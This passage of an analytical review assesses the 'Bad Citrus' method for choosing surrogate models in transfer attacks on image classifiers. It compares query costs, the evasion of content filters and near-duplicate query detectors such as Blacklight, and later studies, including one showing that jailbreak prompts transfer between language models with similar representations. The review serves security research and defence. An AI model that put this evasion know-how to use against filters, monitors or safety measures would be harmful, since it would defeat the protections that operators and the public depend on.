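The direct trial also produces flagged queries, because every adversarial example that fails is a forbidden image that the filter catches. If two thirds of the 1,300 fail, as in the repository's run with five surrogates, about 870 queries are flagged. The smaller signature then costs less than the direct trial if a flagged query costs more than about 35 times as much as an ordinary one. For the larger signature, the threshold is about 146 times. The estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 times is far above both.

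This would be the best argument for the method, but it depends on a filter that returns its scores, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would. If the target returned only labels, the attacker would have to search it without gradients, although Severi and colleagues call such cases rare. Suya and colleagues find that real services commonly return scores for only the few most likely categories, which would make a signature incomplete.

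There may be an exception when a company also sells access to the model behind a filter, as with the commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked. That service returned a rating from 1 to 5 and charged the same for every image, since its customers are expected to send it forbidden ones. But an attacker with such access could also run the direct trial there without penalty, so the cheaper method would again be the better choice.

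### Detectors of similar queries

Even harmless queries can look suspicious if there are enough of them. Severi and colleagues did not test their queries against a detector. If each patch is hidden half the time, any two masked copies of a picture agree on about half their patches.

Several defences look for this kind of repetition. An early one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner stores a compressed description of each query and checks whether new queries are unusually close to stored ones. According to *Blacklight* (2020), it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack on CIFAR-10, partly because it resets after every detection. Blacklight slides a small window across each image and turns the contents into short codes called fingerprints. Images with many fingerprints in common are probably versions of each other. Such a system should easily match masked copies with large unchanged areas.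 The direct trial should be less conspicuous because it sends each picture only 13 times, with different changes each time.

Detectors of this kind can miss attacks and raise false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports a modified attack that evaded Blacklight and cites an earlier one that did the same. Both attacks search on the target, so their success is only indirect evidence about LIME queries. The paper also points out that an honest customer may set off a false alarm by sending many similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera.

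### Whether real attackers would bother

All these comparisons assume that the attacker is choosing between technical methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found tricks that had been around for decades.

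The phishing data could miss successful gradient-based attacks, because a page that made the detector confidently wrong would not appear among the uncertain ones. An incident database likewise contains only incidents that somebody noticed and understood. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

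Their point about costs is harder to dismiss. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and the winners apparently saved queries by taking more time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's work. *Bad Citrus* also counts only queries. Collecting suitable surrogates, computing their signatures and tuning the attack could easily take more than $32 worth of a skilled person's time.

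Later papers have not settled the dispute. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would do the same maliciously. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion of network intrusion detectors. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by picking changes at random. If so, research on gradient attacks remains informative about simpler ones, but this does not support the method in *Bad Citrus*, which looks for a close surrogate in order to use its gradients.

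### What Severi and colleagues claim for the method

*Bad Citrus* came out shortly before the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues and takes no position on what attackers currently do. Severi and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce an attacker's costs and write that it "is not designed to increase adversarial success per-se". The best available surrogate and the attack's settings limit how many examples succeed. An attacker without a large and varied collection of surrogates would gain little from measuring distances.

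They justify publishing an offensive technique by arguing that defenders should know about it and can use it to estimate attackers' costs more accurately. That is reasonable, but a defender needs to know the cost of the cheapest attack that works. For a paid service that returns scores and penalises nobody, the direct trial is the better guide. A defender who assumed that choosing a surrogate takes 32,000 queries would overestimate the cost by a factor of about 25.

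Severi and colleagues add that evasion can protect innocent people, such as political activists who want to avoid facial recognition under a dictatorship. Their method may be of limited use to those activists, because a face recognition system may return only "match" or "mismatch", as Suya and colleagues point out, and that would rule out LIME.

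## Later tests of choosing a surrogate by similarity

The evidence in *Bad Citrus* comes from 13 classifiers of small images and one commercial model. Maho and colleagues ran the closest independent test of the same idea and presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023. They also used a method for detecting stolen models to choose a surrogate, but they had many more models and judged an attack by how much it had to change an image before the target misclassified it.

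### A test on 48 ImageNet classifiers

Maho and colleagues collected 48 ImageNet classifiers from 15 architecture families, and 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly. They used each classifier in turn as the target. The attacker could choose among about 45 surrogates, because the researchers left out any with the same architecture as the target.

They did not rank surrogates by transfer rate. A surrogate that is hard to fool forces the attacker to make large changes, and large changes fool most targets whatever their direction. The researchers therefore kept only the direction of each attack and measured the distortion (roughly the average change per pixel) at which the target first makes a mistake. They scored each surrogate by

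T = (d_query − d_transfer) / (d_query − d_white)

Here d_transfer is the average distortion that the transferred attack needs, d_query is the average for the best of three label-only attacks on the target with 2,000 queries per image, and d_white is the average for the best of four white-box attacks on the target. If the white-box attack needs a distortion of 1 and the query attack needs 9, a transferred attack that needs 5 scores 0.5. One that needs 11 scores −0.25, which is worse than having no surrogate.

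The main results are for DI, an attack that randomly transforms the image as it runs so that the result depends less on the quirks of one surrogate.

| How the attacker chooses | Queries before the attack | Score, one surrogate | Score, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By similarity to the target | 200 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By results on the attacker's other models | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
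| By both (FiT) | 200 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Choosing a single surrogate by similarity closes half the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. This result supports the central idea of *Bad Citrus* on larger images, with more models and a different measure of similarity.

In the third row, the attacker tries each adversarial example on the other models in the collection and prefers the surrogate whose example fools them with the least distortion. This requires no queries to the target, yet it scores 0.38, about twice as much as similarity. Adding similarity raises the score by only 0.02. Attacking three random surrogates together also takes no preliminary queries and scores 0.43, slightly better than one surrogate chosen with FiT.

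Using fewer surrogates can work better. Against one target, 20 random surrogates scored 0.47 together, while the three that FiT picked from that set scored 0.56.

### Why similarity alone falls short

Maho and colleagues give two reasons, and both apply to the Zest distance. The first is that the distance between two models is the same in both directions, but attacks may transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. One model in their collection was a good surrogate for every target, and another was always a bad one. VGG-11 shows the same asymmetry in the experiments by Severi and colleagues. Other models' adversarial examples seldom fooled it, but its own examples fooled DenseNet-121 29% of the time.

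The second reason is that the best surrogate depends on the image. For a given target, one surrogate usually stood out, but it was the best for only about 60% of the images. A similarity measure, like a Zest signature, picks the same surrogate for every image.

FiT deals with both problems by multiplying two numbers:

FiT = similarity to the target × 1 / (average distortion needed on the attacker's other models)

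Suppose surrogate A has a similarity of 0.6 to the target, and its adversarial example for a certain image needs an average distortion of 10 to fool the other models. Surrogate B has a similarity of 0.5, but its example needs a distortion of 5. A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.10, so the attacker uses B for this image, although A is more similar to the target.

The results table of Maho and colleagues has a row for "ASR", or attack success rate, which scores −0.21 with one surrogate and 0.53 with three. They do not define the row, but they list it among the measures that use only the attacker's own models, so it is not a test of trying every surrogate on the target. It presumably means choosing the surrogate whose attacks fool the attacker's models most often, regardless of distortion. With one surrogate, this is slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because it favours surrogates whose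 attacks make large changes. This would be less of a problem under a fixed budget like the one in *Bad Citrus*, where no surrogate can make larger changes than the others.

The study was unfair to similarity in one respect, because Maho and colleagues left out models with the target's architecture, which a similarity measure is best at finding. Within the MobileNet and RexNet families, scores came close to 0.7, well above the 0.52 of the best model from outside the family. Zest usually picks out a related model when the library contains one, so an attacker with such a library could gain more than the table shows.

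### What the scores mean for PGD

*Bad Citrus* relies on PGD, which does much worse than DI in this test. PGD scores −0.01 when FiT chooses the surrogate and only 0.29 with the best possible choices.

A score near 0 means that the transferred attack distorts images about as much as an attack that uses 2,000 queries per image. That is a good result for an attacker who mainly wants to save queries, because the transferred attack needs only 200 queries in total to choose surrogates, plus a few per image to find the right distortion. If it needs ten per image, attacking 100 images takes 1,200 queries instead of 200,000.

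Still, an attacker has little reason to stay with PGD. Switching to DI takes no extra queries and raises the score under FiT by 0.41, which is more than the gain from choosing a surrogate by similarity instead of at random. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could tune their attack further, but they did not test an attack designed for transfer.

How much the choice of surrogate matters also depends on how much distortion the attack is allowed. For a photograph of a computer mouse, Maho and colleagues report that the best surrogate needed a distortion of 5.6 brightness levels, the one chosen by FiT 8.1, a random one 35.9 and the worst 87.8. Under the limit of about 25 levels in the main experiment of *Bad Citrus*, attacks using the first two surrogates would succeed and attacks using the other two would fail. When the limit is generous, a rough measure of similarity can be enough,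 because the attacker only has to avoid the bad surrogates.

### Measuring similarity with fewer queries

The similarity measure in this study, called FBI, needs far fewer queries than Zest. The attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target and calculates how well each surrogate's outputs predict the target's. The method needs only labels, so it also works on services that do not return scores. According to Maho and colleagues, using more than 200 photographs brings no further improvement.

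A Zest signature takes 160 times as many queries as sending 200 photographs if it uses 32 reference images, and 640 times as many if it uses 128. Even trying 13 surrogates directly takes 1,300 queries. At AWS's prices, the 200 photographs cost 20 cents. They are also all different and harmless, so there is no obvious reason for them to trigger a content filter or a detector of near-identical queries. This removes much of the reason to use Zest, but not the reason to choose a surrogate by similarity. Nobody has compared the two measures on the same surrogates, so Zest may still rank them more accurately.

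A December 2024 study by Godinot and colleagues also suggests that a small number of queries can be enough. It tested methods for detecting stolen models, including Zest, and most stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. The study's own simple baseline matched or beat most of the more complex methods. It takes only images that the first model misclassifies and checks whether the second model gives the same wrong answer.

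They prove a lower bound that explains why mistakes are so informative. For an image that the first model gets wrong,

chance that the two models disagree ≥ (D − e₂) / e₁

where D is the share of all images on which they disagree, and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Suppose both models are wrong on 10% of images and disagree on 15%. A random image then has a 15% chance of showing a difference between them. An image that the first model gets wrong has at least a (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 50% chance.

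The baseline might therefore also let an attacker measure similarity with little effort. Godinot and colleagues did not test that use, and they warn that the existing benchmarks are too easy because most of the stolen models in them are simple to tell apart from unrelated ones.

### Comparing the insides of networks

Zest and FBI compare models' outputs. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, instead compared the internal activations of 20 image networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of images in a set, then compares these similarities between two networks to give a score from 0 to 1. It requires access to both networks' activations, so it is better suited to a designer estimating the risk to a new model than to an outside attacker.

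Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer. They tried four kinds of correlation on 14 attacks, and no attack showed a clear relationship across all the networks. Some coefficients exceeded 0.8, but these reflected very small differences in success rate. For attacks built on AlexNet, for example, the rates varied by only 7 percentage points.

The networks' similarity scores may have varied too little for a fair test. They ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05. CKA also groups models differently from Zest. Under CKA, DenseNets were unlike every other architecture, whereas under Zest they were almost as close to ResNets as to each other. The negative result therefore applies to similarity as measured by CKA and does not contradict the correlations in *Bad Citrus*.

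Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests. They gave it the similarity of each pair of networks and the number of layers in each. For targeted black-box attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate. For the targeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest effective change, 91% were that close. But for untargeted PGD and a simpler one-step relative of it, only 1.3% were, and the tree's average squared error was 19% larger than if it had always guessed the mean.

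These results are weak evidence that similarity predicts attack success. The attacks that the tree predicted well had nearly constant success rates, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and always guessing the mean was right for roughly a fifth of them. The layer counts also nearly identify each network, so the tree may have learned which targets are easy to fool. A tree without the similarity scores would show whether they contributed anything, but Klause and Bunzel do not report one. Success rates varied widely for PGD, the attack that matters for *Bad Citrus*, and the tree failed to predict them.

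Attacks made directly on a network succeeded 87% of the time on average, but most kinds of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after transfer. Transferred attacks normally succeed less often than direct ones, so these figures may not be comparable with the transfer rates in other studies.

Attacks built on small networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best, in line with the 2019 rule favouring simple surrogates. Large networks were the easiest to fool. VGG-11 was among the hardest, as Severi and colleagues had also found.

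### Using similarity to test a model before release

A company could use the same measurements to find out how exposed its own model is. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that companies test a new model with attacks built on at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including at least one similar to the model and one dissimilar. They reason that nobody can test every possible attack, and that several similar surrogates would probably expose the same weaknesses.

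The advice is reasonable, because dissimilar surrogates can also produce effective attacks. Maho and colleagues found that attacks built on ConViT networks transferred exceptionally well to Twins networks, although the architectures are very different. A company that tested its model only against attacks from similar surrogates would miss cases like this.

Cox and Bunzel did not test whether their selection finds more weaknesses than a random one. They suggest CKA thresholds of about 0.55 for similar surrogates and 0.35 for dissimilar ones, but advise companies to adjust these to their own case. In the data from Klause and Bunzel, both values lie two standard deviations from the mean, so few pairs of networks would meet either threshold. Cox and Bunzel also say the earlier study showed that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks, but they leave out that it failed to do so with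 PGD.

Unlike an attacker, a company can compute the gradients of its own model, so it could measure the gradient alignment from the 2019 study directly instead of relying on a substitute for it.

### Language models and models that read images

Recent work on language models provides the clearest evidence that similarity causes transfer. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 20 models with public weights on 33 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that lead a model to give answers it should refuse. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts, and if it worked strongly on the first model.

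They then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks transferred more often. This is stronger evidence that similarity affects transfer than the correlations in *Bad Citrus*, which could arise because a third property, such as a model's size, affects both. Transfer also depended on how strong an attack was on the first model, which supports the suspicion that weak examples from VGG-19 inflated some of those correlations.

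Attacks do not always transfer between models that give similar answers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), Gupta and colleagues ask why altered images often fail to transfer between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. They argue that each model encodes images in its own way, and that these encodings do not match across models. Text enters the models in a more standard form, and text jailbreaks do transfer between them.

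For example, suppose two models give the same answers but store two internal features in the opposite order, and only one of those features affects the answer. An attack that changes the first feature might fool one model and have no effect on the other. A measure based on answers, such as Zest, would put the distance between these models at zero and wrongly predict perfect transfer. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks transferred again when they aligned the models' internal codes.

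This objection does not apply to the attacks in *Bad Citrus*, which change the pixels that every classifier receives. Gupta and colleagues agree that such attacks transfer readily between image classifiers. But the method may not work on systems that combine several models.

### The reception of *Bad Citrus*

*Bad Citrus* has attracted little attention, and papers that cite it are hard to find. Maho and colleagues, Klause and Bunzel, and Cox and Bunzel all work on closely related questions but do not cite it. The 2019 study has been much more influential. Klause and Bunzel draw on it, as do Cox and Bunzel.

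The 2025 taxonomy from NIST also omits the paper, even though Oprea co-wrote both. Its section on transfer describes attackers who train a surrogate themselves, either using queries to the target or by combining several models without queries. It takes two factors that affect transfer from the 2019 study, the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. It does not list gradient alignment, the property that a model distance is meant to stand in for, or discuss choosing among existing models by measured distance.

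Training a surrogate is a serious alternative to choosing one. The attacker could use the 32,000 queries for the smaller Zest signature to label 32,000 pictures instead, more than half as many as CIFAR-10 contains, and train a model on them to imitate the target. Severi and colleagues do not compare their method with this option.
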